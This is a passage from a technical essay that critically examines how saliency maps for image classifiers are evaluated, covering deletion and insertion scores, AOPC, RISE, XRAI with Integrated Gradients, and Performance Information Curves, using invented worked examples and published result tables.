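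RISE may have an advantage on deletion because both RISE and the test set pixels to zero and record the probability of the class. The insertion result is better evidence for RISE, since that test fills the missing pixels with blur, which RISE never uses. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which introduced a competing method, also found a clear insertion lead for RISE on 2,000 ImageNet images. RISE scored between 0.439 and 0.546 over four comparisons, while a random order scored between 0.115 and 0.233. The RISE scores are well below the 0.67 and 0.73 in the original paper, so insertion scores from different set-ups are not comparable.

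Scores from different classifiers are not comparable either. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet50 and that this makes sense because it is the better classifier. Their table supports this only for insertion, since every method has a better deletion score on VGG16, possibly because a less confident classifier produces lower curves throughout. Lower curves improve the deletion score but worsen the insertion score. If a classifier's probabilities were all 10% lower, both scores would fall by 10% with no change in the maps.

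RISE did less well at localisation on ResNet50. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies inside the object's bounding box. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, RISE scored 88.9% and CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 90.6%. Petsiuk and colleagues stress that good pointing accuracy may not correlate with what causes the network's decisions.

### Deletion and AOPC

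Let $h_k$ be the class score after $k$ of $L$ removals, and let $\bar h$ be the mean of all $L+1$ points on the curve. For one image, the AOPC formula, which averages the drop from the original score, reduces to

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(h_0 - h_k\right) = h_0 - \bar h$$

Since $h_0$ does not depend on the map, AOPC and the mean of the curve rank saliency maps identically, whether for one image or averaged over a dataset.

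The deletion score is an area, and software often computes areas with the trapezoid rule, which gives the two end points half weight:

$$\mathrm{Area} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{L} h_k - \frac{h_0 + h_L}{2}\right) = \frac{(L+1)\,\bar h}{L} - \frac{h_0 + h_L}{2L}$$

If the test removes the whole image and uses a fixed replacement, $h_L$ is also the same for every map, so the area still ranks the maps in the same order as AOPC. If the test stops early, $h_L$ depends on the map and the order can change. Suppose two maps produce the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.4, 0.25 over two steps, after which the test stops. AOPC is 0.40 for the first map and 0.38 for the second, so the first is better. The trapezoid areas are 0.500 and 0.4875, so by this measure the second is better. The rankings differ because the two calculations weight the last score differently. This matters little with hundreds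 of steps, unless the maps are nearly tied.

Published AOPC and deletion scores differ in experimental setup as well as in formula. The 2015 photograph test replaced pixels with noise and stopped early, while Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant and continued until none were left. Some papers also measure a different output. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, compute deletion on logits instead of probabilities. A logit can fall a long way while the softmax output stays near 1, so this change alone can alter how saliency methods rank.

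### Insertion and least relevant first

An image in which only the top $k$ locations are visible is the same as one from which all the other locations have gone. Let $r_1, \dots, r_L$ be the locations from most to least relevant. After $k$ insertions, $r_1$ to $r_k$ show the original and $r_{k+1}$ to $r_L$ show the replacement. Removing the least relevant locations first (LeRF) produces that same image after $L-k$ steps, so

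$$f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{insertion}}\right) = f\left(x^{(L-k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\right)$$

If insertion and LeRF use the same replacement value, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve in reverse, so the areas under the two curves are equal. For map A in the previous section's example, the LeRF scores were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Insertion gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0.68.

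Gevaert and colleagues state this equality for runs that cover the whole image. Their formulas omit each curve's starting point, so their insertion average includes the full image but not the blank one, and their LeRF average does the reverse. The two averages differ by the gap between the full and blank scores, divided by the number of steps. This difference is negligible for 50,176 single pixels and the same for every map, but with four regions and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 it would be 0.2.

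Stopping early breaks the equality. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies change only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. If both runs stop at 30%, the insertion run tests images with 70% to 100% of their pixels missing, while the LeRF run tests images with at most 30% missing, so the two runs have no images in common.

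*Poly-CAM* proposes subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Because it replaces pixels with the same blurred image in both tests, the result equals the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves (ABPC), which Samek and colleagues defined in 2015, up to a constant factor that depends on how the area is summed. For map A, the difference between the means is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, as found earlier.

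### Two replacements break the relation

Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels with grey in deletion and with a blurred version of the image in insertion. Their insertion score is still a LeRF score, but for removal by blurring, so reversing a LeRF run that uses grey does not reproduce it. The difference between their two scores is also not an ABPC, because the MoRF and LeRF curves in an ABPC use the same replacement.

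The choice between grey and blur can change which map scores best. Suppose an image has two regions, one of plain colour and one of fine texture. The class score is 0.1 with neither region, and the colour adds 0.5 and the texture 0.3. Grey removes both contributions. Blur removes the texture's contribution but lowers the colour's only from 0.5 to 0.4, because a plain patch looks much the same when blurred. The blurred image scores 0.5.

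| Test | Colour ranked first | Texture ranked first | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with grey | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 (mean 0.47) | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 (mean 0.53) | colour first |
| Insertion with grey | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 (mean 0.53) | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 (mean 0.47) | colour first |
| Insertion with blur | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 (mean 0.67) | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 (mean 0.73) | texture first |

When both tests use grey, deletion and insertion rank the maps the same way. With RISE's choices, the map that ranks colour first does better on deletion and the other does better on insertion, even though the model and the maps are the same. Maps that rank detail early do better on insertion with blur because the blurred canvas already supplies most of the colour.

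The agreement in the first two rows holds for any model whose score is a sum of separate contributions. Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with zero as the replacement, the ordering with the best deletion score also has the best insertion score. A slightly stronger result follows directly. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of location $i$, so that removing the location lowers the score by $c_i$. After $k$ steps, the two curves are

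$$h^{\text{del}}_k = f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{r_i}, \qquad h^{\text{ins}}_k = f(0) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{r_i}$$

where $f(0)$ is the score of the blank image. They always add up to $f(x) + f(0)$, whatever the order of removal. The insertion score is therefore a constant minus the deletion score, and the two tests rank every pair of maps in the same way. Reporting both would add no information.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts both tests to models that locate objects, and calls insertion a "symmetric" metric. This is exactly right when evidence is additive and both tests use the same replacement for removed pixels.

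The same formulas explain a remark in *Look at the Variance!* that the first steps largely determine both scores. The top location's contribution affects every point on the curve after the first, while the last location's contribution affects only the final point. Over four steps, the top location counts four times as much as the last.

### Redundant and joint evidence

Image classifiers are not additive, so how much one region matters can depend on which others are visible. The two tests can therefore disagree even when they use the same replacement. In an invented example, an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and only A and B contain evidence for the class. Map 1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D. Map 2 ranks them A, C, B, D, wrongly putting an irrelevant region ahead of B.

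In the first case, the evidence is redundant, so the class score is 0.9 if either region A or region B is visible and 0.1 if both are missing. In the second case, the evidence is joint, so the score is 0.9 only if both regions are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each score in brackets is the mean of the five points on the curve.

| Evidence | Test | Map 1: A, B, C, D | Map 2: A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
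| Either A or B is enough | Deletion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (0.42) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 (0.58) |
| Either A or B is enough | Insertion | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (0.74) | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (0.74) |
| Both A and B are needed | Deletion | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (0.26) | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (0.26) |
| Both A and B are needed | Insertion | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (0.58) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 (0.42) |

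When the evidence is redundant, deletion gives map 1 the better score, because the class score doesn't fall until both A and B are removed. Insertion gives the maps equal scores of 0.74, because restoring A alone brings the class score back to 0.9. Even a map that ranked B last would score 0.74.

When the class score depends on both A and B, removing A alone destroys it, so deletion cannot distinguish the maps. Insertion distinguishes them because the score stays at 0.1 until B is restored.

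Deletion tests whether a map marks every copy of redundant evidence, and insertion tests whether it marks every part of joint evidence. Photographs are likely to contain both kinds. In a picture of two goldfish, either fish may be enough for the classifier, while it may recognise another object only from several parts together. Two maps with equal scores on one test may still score differently on the other.

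Subtracting deletion from insertion separates the maps in both cases, giving 0.32 for map 1 and 0.16 for map 2. Because these differences are the same in both cases, you need the two separate scores to tell whether the evidence was redundant or joint.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* traces the flaws of Pixel-Flipping and its variants to the assumption that input features are decoupled, so that each can be tested separately. A ranking of regions by importance can't show whether the model needs two regions together or only one of them.

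Attribution methods can run into the same problem. In the redundant case, covering one region at a time causes no drop, so occlusion gives all four regions a value of zero and their order is arbitrary. RISE hides regions in random combinations. If each region is visible half the time, RISE gives A and B a value of 0.9 and C and D a value of 0.7, so it ranks the relevant regions first. In the joint case the values are 0.5 and 0.3, and the order is again correct. This may partly explain why the sliding window came last in the ImageNet table, though Petsiuk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

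The choice of test also affects how detailed a map should be. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduced HSIC attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between the class score and which patches are visible. On 1,000 ImageNet images with the small network MobileNetV2, a finer grid of patches gave sharper maps and better deletion scores, while a coarser grid gave better insertion scores. The paper explains that a spread-out map restores more of the secondary information early, which helps on insertion because that test starts from an empty image. It gives this as the reason RISE did best on insertion and HSIC attribution did best on deletion. Joint evidence would also favor spread-out maps on insertion, since they are more likely to restore some of each necessary part.

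Both *Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance!* prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it. This is a good reason to trust the early part of a deletion curve more. But when the class score depends on two parts of the image together, removing the first part collapses the score, so a paper that reports only deletion cannot show whether the map also found the second.

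## XRAI: ranking regions instead of pixels, 2019

Kapishnikov and colleagues developed XRAI at Google Research because they found that Integrated Gradients (IG) can give misleading values to single pixels. XRAI averages IG's values over regions of the image and ranks the regions. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, the name is short for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals".

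### Integrated Gradients and the baseline image

A plain gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If a classifier is already certain that a photograph shows a beetle, a small change to any pixel may barely move the score, so the gradient can be close to zero even on the beetle. IG, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, instead follows the score along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$. The path runs through blends of the two images, and the attribution of pixel $i$ is

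$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the class score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to the pixel along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the pixel travels.

These attributions have a property called completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline:

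$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's slope times its total change in value. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the score. If the softmax output for "beetle" is 0.90 on the photograph and 0.02 on a black image, the attributions add up to 0.88. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that completeness is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on the dataset or the network. But completeness fixes only the total, which can be divided among the pixels in many ways.

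Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so completeness holds only approximately. Google Cloud, which offers XRAI in its Vertex AI service, suggests starting with 50 steps and adding more, up to its limit of 100, until the attributions add up closely enough.

The factor $x_i - x_i'$ makes the result depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets zero attribution however much the classifier relies on it. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this with a photograph of a black beetle, where IG leaves the centre of the beetle blank and marks bright pixels in the background. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white objects.

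XRAI therefore runs IG from a black baseline and a white baseline and combines the two maps. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel with value $x$ is $x$ away from black and $1-x$ away from white, so the two distances add up to 1. A black pixel gets its whole attribution from the white run. If brightening such a pixel lowers the "beetle" score, with an average slope of −0.4 along the path from white, its attribution is $(0-1) \times (-0.4) = 0.4$, so its darkness counts as evidence for the beetle.

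Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that every pixel now has an equal chance of contributing to the map. Each pixel's distances to black and white do add up to the same total, but the slopes still come from different images for different pixels. A black pixel's attribution depends only on how the classifier responds to blends of the image with white, and a white pixel's depends only on how it responds to blends with black.

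They also considered using several random baselines, which would avoid the exact zeros. But the map would then change from run to run, and the random patterns could leave false marks in it. Running time would also grow with the number of baselines.

### Zero attribution for a decisive pixel

Another problem remains even with two baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues demonstrated it with invented images of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In place of a classifier, they used a function that returns 1.0 when both pixels have the value 127. At the other points of a 20 × 20 grid, it returns a random number between 0 and 0.5, and smooth interpolation gives the values between grid points. When both pixels are 127, moving either one to another grid value drops the output below 0.5 and reverses the decision, so the decision there depends on both pixels.

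They wanted an attribution method to satisfy at least a weak condition, which they call Perturbation-$\epsilon$. If setting pixel $x_i$ to zero, with the others fixed, changes the output by $\Delta y$, the pixel's attribution must satisfy

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \geq \epsilon\, \Delta y$$

With a small $\epsilon$, this requires only that a pixel that matters gets some attribution. If removing a pixel lowers the output by 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, an attribution of 0.007 is enough. The condition relaxes an earlier one, Sensitivity-1, which requires the attribution to equal the change in the output.

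Plain gradients fail because the slope at the top of a peak is zero, and multiplying the gradient by the pixel value still gives zero. IG adds up slopes along a whole path, but Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it can still give one of the two pixels an attribution of zero.

This happens when effects along the path cancel. From a black baseline, both pixels rise together from 0 to 127. Suppose the rise in $x_1$ lowers the output by a total of 0.4 early in the path and raises it by 0.4 near the peak. Its attribution is then zero and, by completeness, $x_2$ receives the whole difference in output, even though the two pixels are equally important at the peak. The result depends on how the function behaves far from the image, which in a real network could vary with the initial weights or the learning rate.

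The simulation proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. The simulated function, an isolated peak surrounded by random values, is also unlike most trained classifiers, which usually give similar outputs for similar images.

Perturbation-$\epsilon$ also misses some faulty attributions. Setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, so $\Delta y$ is zero and an attribution of zero satisfies the condition. It would therefore not have detected the problem with the black beetle. An attribution of zero also satisfies the condition for a pixel that counts against the class, because removing that pixel raises the output and $\Delta y$, which measures the fall in output, is negative.

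### The algorithm

XRAI first divides the image into segments, using a method by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher that merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Higher values of the method's scale parameter give larger segments. To avoid relying on one setting, Kapishnikov and colleagues segment the image six times, with scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. Each run covers the whole image, so the segments overlap heavily and their total area is about six times that of the image. A dog's eye might be its own segment at one scale and part of a segment covering the whole head at another.

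XRAI ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels and expands the rest by 5 pixels. Segment boundaries usually follow edges in the image, and IG often gives related values to the pixels on either side of an edge. The expansion keeps both sides of a thin edge in one segment. It also makes small segments much larger. For example, a segment of 4 × 5 pixels expanded by 5 pixels in every direction becomes 14 × 15, growing from 20 pixels to 210.

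The algorithm then builds up a mask $M$, which starts empty, by adding one segment at a time:

```
M = empty mask;  T = empty list
while segments remain and M does not cover the image:
    for each remaining segment s:
        gain(s) = mean attribution of the pixels of s outside M
    pick the segment with the largest gain
    add its pixels to M and take it off the list of segments
    append M to T
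return T
```

In symbols, with $A_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$ and $s \setminus M$ for the part of segment $s$ outside the mask, the gain is

$$g_s = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Pixels that enter the mask earlier rank higher, so the list $T$ contains the ranking. Stopping when the mask reaches a chosen area shows the most important part of the image. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% covers one bird and the top 10% covers both. All the pixels added in one step have the same rank, so a test that removes pixels one at a time needs a rule for breaking ties.

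XRAI runs the classifier only during the IG stage. With 50 steps from each of two baselines, it needs 100 gradient computations, while RISE needs thousands of runs on masked images.

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify the selection rule by arguing from completeness that the region with the more positive *sum* should matter more. But their algorithm uses the *average*, which can rank regions differently. A large region with weak evidence throughout can have a higher sum than a small region with strong evidence. The average suits a removal test that plots the score against the area restored. If the regions don't overlap and their contributions add up, restoring the regions with the highest average first produces the largest possible area under the curve.

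### A worked example with six pixels

Suppose IG gives six pixels, $p_1$ to $p_6$, the attributions 0.30, −0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 and −0.05. The segmentation produces four overlapping segments. The table shows each segment's gain at every step, counting only pixels not yet in the mask.

| Step | {p1, p2} | {p3, p4} | {p1, p2, p3, p4, p5} | {p5, p6} | Pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | **0.15** | 0.08 | −0.025 | p3, p4 |
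| 2 | **0.05** | – | 0.033 | −0.025 | p1, p2 |
| 3 | – | – | **0.00** | −0.025 | p5 |
| 4 | – | – | – | **−0.05** | p6 |

XRAI adds $p_1$, the pixel with the highest attribution, only at the second step, because its neighbour $p_2$ lowers the average attribution of their segment. Ranking single pixels would give the order $p_1, p_3, p_4, p_5, p_6, p_2$. XRAI instead adds $p_2$, the strongest evidence against the class, before the nearly neutral $p_5$ and $p_6$.

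XRAI recalculates the gains after each step, which also affects the result. Short descriptions of XRAI often omit the recalculation. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022), for example, describes the method as ranking regions by their mean importance. If XRAI calculated the averages only once, the five-pixel segment would come second with an average of 0.08, and $p_5$ would enter together with $p_1$ and $p_2$. But that average comes largely from $p_3$ and $p_4$, which are already in the mask.

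If each pixel is assigned the gain of the step that added it, the six values become 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.00 and −0.05. They still add up to 0.35, as the original attributions did, so completeness still holds. This fits Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, which describes XRAI as redistributing IG attributions to regions. In a colour image, completeness also requires adding up each pixel's three channel values, but the published algorithm doesn't specify how to combine them.

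Whether XRAI's order is better than the pixel order depends on whether IG's values for the pixels are correct. The table shows how much the class score rises as pixels are added back to a blank image in two cases. In the first, IG's values are exact and contributions add up. In the second, the true contributions of $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 0.05 each, and IG's values of 0.30 and −0.20 are wrong by amounts that cancel.

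| Pixels restored | Values exact: pixel order | Values exact: XRAI | Errors in p1 and p2: pixel order | Errors in p1 and p2: XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Averaging within a segment improves XRAI's results when errors in the values cancel out, but worsens them when the values are exact, because it discards useful detail. The attributions are the same in both cases, so XRAI cannot detect which one applies.

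### Two versions of the gain

The gain in the published algorithm is not the one behind the published results. In a footnote, Kapishnikov and colleagues write that the gain can use either $s \setminus M$ or the union $s \cup M$. They report results for the union but add that subtraction can produce better ones. The union version averages over the whole mask as it would be after adding the segment:

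$$g_s^{\cup} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s \cup M)} \sum_{i \in s \cup M} A_i$$

In the six-pixel example, both versions give the same order. At the second step, the union gains are 0.10 for {p1, p2}, 0.08 for the five-pixel segment and 0.0625 for {p5, p6}, so {p1, p2} comes next, as it does in the other version.

The subtraction and union versions can choose different segments when segments vary in size. Suppose the mask contains 100 pixels with an average attribution of 1.0. Segment X would add 100 pixels with an average of 0.6, and segment Y would add 10 pixels with an average of 0.1. Subtraction chooses X because its new pixels have the higher average. The union version chooses Y because adding X would lower the mask's average to 0.80, while adding Y would lower it only to 0.92. Both versions add the densest segment first, so later segments usually lower the average. The union version then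 favours small segments because they lower it less, even if their attribution is low. This may be why subtraction can work better, although the footnote gives no reason.

The footnote refers readers to the open-source code released by PAIR, a Google research group, for details. This reference directly follows the remark about subtraction, which suggests that the code subtracts, but neither the footnote nor the README of PAIR's *Saliency Library* states which version the code uses. If the code does subtract, studies that use the library test a somewhat different method from the one whose results appeared in 2019.

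### Whether sums over regions are more reliable

Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that in the two-pixel simulation the attributions of the single pixels are unreliable, but "their combination always adds up to 1.0". By the formula, the total is 1.0 minus the output at the baseline, so it equals 1.0 only if the baseline scores zero. The observation is weak support for XRAI, because the two pixels are the whole image and completeness guarantees the total for any whole image. A method that divided this total between the pixels at random would give the same sum. XRAI compares regions that each cover part of an image, and completeness does not determine the sum within each region.

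The same failure can in fact occur with whole regions. Take an image with two regions and let the classifier respond only to their average brightness, $u_1$ and $u_2$, through the same function $f$ as in the simulation. If region 1 has $n$ pixels, each of them has $1/n$ of the slope of $f$ with respect to $u_1$. Adding up the attributions over the region gives

$$\sum_{i \in \text{region } 1} \mathrm{IG}_i = (u_1 - u_1') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(u' + \alpha(u - u')\right)}{\partial u_1}\, d\alpha$$

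This is exactly what pixel $x_1$ received in the simulation. If IG gave that pixel zero, it now gives zero to the whole region, even if the region contains thousands of pixels. Summing the pixels' attributions doesn't help because the cancellation happens along the path rather than between neighbouring pixels.

Averaging does help against random errors that differ from pixel to pixel. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ pixels has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.05\sigma$ for 400 pixels. But neighbouring pixels often share errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

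$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, it is $0.32\sigma$ for the same 400 pixels, and even a very large region would barely lower it.

Two photographs in the paper give more direct support. In one of a balloon, some regions contain pixels with high attributions, but the attributions sum to nearly zero over each region, so XRAI leaves those regions out. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals have pixels with positive and negative attributions, but for the class "cat" the sum is positive inside the cat's bounding box and negative inside the dog's. These boxes contain whole objects, though, while many of XRAI's segments are much smaller.

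Even for whole objects, the sum has no single correct value. In the cat-and-dog example, adding the dog after the cat lowers the "cat" output from 1.0 to 0.6, so the dog contributes −0.4. If the dog came first, the output would presumably stay near zero, so the dog would contribute almost nothing, and adding the cat would then raise the output to 0.6. Both divisions satisfy completeness because the contributions total 0.6 either way. The cat ranks above the dog in both cases, so this ambiguity affects the ranking less than the values.

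The argument for ranking regions instead of pixels is partly sound. Averaging over a region reduces scattered errors, and XRAI outscored IG in the paper's own evaluation curves, which is indirect evidence that such errors matter in practice. But averaging does not reduce errors that affect a whole region in the same direction.

### What depends on the segmentation

XRAI segments the image by colour, without using the classifier. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that nothing in the algorithm explicitly selects segments that make sense to people. The segments still tend to follow the outlines of objects, because objects often have visible edges. These outlines would be the same for any classifier, so a neat outline in an XRAI map is not evidence that the classifier recognised the object as a whole.

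Using six scales makes the method less dependent on any one segmentation. Suppose a classifier relies on a small logo of 5 × 6 pixels with a total attribution of 0.30. If the logo lies within a plain background segment of 3,000 pixels whose other attributions are zero, the segment's average is 0.0001. A less important segment of 1,000 pixels with a total of 0.20 averages 0.0002 and ranks higher. If a finer scale gives the logo its own segment, expansion enlarges that segment to 15 × 16 pixels, and it ranks first with an average of 0.00125. A faint watermark with no clear edge might not form its own segment at any scale, so XRAI could rank it low even though IG had found it.

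Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* also lists low contrast as a limit. XRAI works poorly on images that are all one shade, such as X-rays, for which Google recommends IG instead. It also works poorly on very tall or wide images such as panoramas, and very large images can slow it down. The page doesn't explain the problem with X-rays, but such images have few of the colour differences that the segmentation relies on.

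XRAI's regions can show details that Grad-CAM's smoother maps hide. In a photograph of a Sussex spaniel, XRAI picked out both eyes and the snout separately, whereas Grad-CAM started at one eye and spread outwards. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that when a picture contained several objects, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the space between them. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the difference occurs.

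### What XRAI inherits from Integrated Gradients

XRAI ranks regions by their IG attributions, so it will rank a decisive region low if IG gives that region almost no attribution. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much for XRAI as for IG, and Google Cloud warns that attributions may change significantly when the baseline does. The path from the baseline to the image also matters, and Sarpong and Commey list alternatives to the straight line, such as paths that adapt to the model or move from a blurred image to a sharp one.

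Google Cloud lets users replace the black baseline with a blurred one and switch on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Two maps labelled "XRAI" may therefore be based on different attributions.

The published algorithm can combine the segments with any attribution method, and *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* uses this to compare several methods on medical scans. But XRAI relies on signed values, which let evidence for and against a class cancel, so a method that produces only positive values changes what the ranking means. With absolute values in the six-pixel example, {p1, p2} would have an average of 0.25 and enter first instead of second.

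Kapishnikov and colleagues also claim that XRAI passes a sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which tests whether a saliency map changes when random weights replace the network's learned ones. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that Adebayo's team found that IG did not convincingly pass the visual part of this check. They argue that XRAI must depend on the model if IG does, because XRAI works on IG's output.

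If the segmentation returned the whole image as a single segment, XRAI would produce the same flat map for every network, regardless of the IG attributions. With many segments, the ranking can respond to the model, but the segment outlines stay the same. Two XRAI maps for different networks could therefore look more alike than the IG maps they are based on, which could affect the check because it measures similarity between images.

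Their evidence is also for IG rather than XRAI. They compared IG maps, made with black and white baselines, for two networks trained on handwritten digits. The map for the network trained on correct labels marked the digit's pixels, while the map for the one trained on random labels was scattered. This is good evidence that the two-baseline version of IG responds to what a network has learned. A direct test of XRAI would randomise the weights layer by layer and compare how the segments rank each time, since their outlines cannot change.

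## The evaluation curves introduced with XRAI, 2019

Most of the original evidence for XRAI comes from Performance Information Curves (PICs), a test introduced in the same paper. The test starts with a blurred photograph and restores the most salient pixels first, as the insertion score does. It plots the classifier's performance against the compressed file size of the partly restored image, whereas the insertion score uses the share of pixels restored.

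Kapishnikov and colleagues built on earlier tests based on the smallest region from which a classifier still predicts the right class. Their curves also show which regions matter after that one. In their example of a husky in the snow, the dog alone may be enough for a correct prediction, but a developer would want to know that the snow is important too.

### From a blurred photograph to a curve

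The procedure has five steps:

1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Restore the original values of the top $k$ per cent of pixels in the saliency map. Kapishnikov and colleagues call the result a *bokeh* image, after the photographic effect of a sharp subject on a blurred background.
3. Compress the bokeh image in the lossless WebP format and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. This ratio is the information level.
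4. Run the classifier on the bokeh image.
5. Repeat this for other values of $k$ and for every photograph, sort all the bokeh images into bins by information level, and calculate the performance in each bin.

The two forms of the curve differ in how they measure performance. The Accuracy Information Curve (AIC) plots the share of bokeh images in each bin that the classifier gets right. The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) plots the median of the ratio

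$$\frac{p_c\left(x^{(k)}\right)}{p_c(x)}$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x^{(k)}$ is the bokeh image and $p_c$ is the softmax output for the original label. The area under either curve is the score of the attribution method, and higher is better.

Suppose a photograph compresses to 50 kilobytes and its blurred copy to 5, which gives the copy an information level of 0.10. Restoring the top 10% of pixels raises the size to 15 kilobytes and the information level to 0.30. If the softmax output is 0.8 on the original and 0.6 on the bokeh image, the ratio is 0.75, which goes into the bin for 0.30.

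The XRAI paper doesn't specify the strength of the blur or the number of bins. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) used a Gaussian blur with a radius of 20 pixels, 25 values of $k$ from 0 to 100, and 100 bins.

Because SIC takes the median, a method can fail completely on almost half the images without lowering its SIC. Suppose a bin holds five bokeh images with ratios of 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the classifier gets the last three right. SIC is 0.9 in that bin, although the mean ratio is 0.54 and AIC is 0.6.

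Because of binning, two methods may also be compared on different photographs. A grainy map can sharply increase the file size after the first few pixels, so its bokeh images may skip the low bins that another method fills. Yang and colleagues found that the low bins contained too few images, which made that part of the curve noisy.

### Why the horizontal axis is file size

Kapishnikov and colleagues considered plotting performance against the area restored, but rejected this for two reasons. First, the top pixels of a grainy map are spread over a large part of the photograph, while the same number of pixels in a coherent region covers only a small part. They argue that an area axis therefore heavily penalises coherent regions, although people find cluttered pictures harder to take in. Second, some pixels are more informative than others. For example, a cat is easy to recognise from a sketch,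 but not from a small patch of fur with the same number of pixels.

The point about clutter concerns readability, not faithfulness, so the axis was chosen partly out of a preference for maps that people can read. PAIR's code library describes PIC as a "human independent metric", which is true only in the sense that no person rates the maps.

A better argument for penalising grainy maps is that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a classifier may be able to infer much of a dog from a tenth of its pixels scattered evenly over its body. Counting those pixels then understates how much of the dog they reveal. File size partly corrects for this, because sharp pixels scattered over a blurred background are hard to compress.

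The choice of axis can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, map P marks scattered pixels and map R marks a connected region.

| Pixels restored | P: softmax ratio | P: information level | R: softmax ratio | R: information level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

P is better at every share of pixels, but R is better on the file-size axis. At an information level of 0.40, R has a ratio of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for P.

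File size is still only a rough measure of the information a classifier can use. Gravel takes more bytes to store than clear sky, whether or not it helps identify the object. A map that correctly ranks a finely textured region first is therefore penalized more than a map that correctly ranks a smooth region first.

### The results for ResNet50 and Inception

Kapishnikov and colleagues computed the curves on ImageNet validation photographs for two networks, ResNet50 and Inception. They compared seven attribution methods with an edge detector and a random order. The table gives the areas under the curves.

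| Method | ResNet50 SIC | ResNet50 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | **0.728** | **0.720** | **0.727** |
| Grad-CAM | **0.760** | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
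| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

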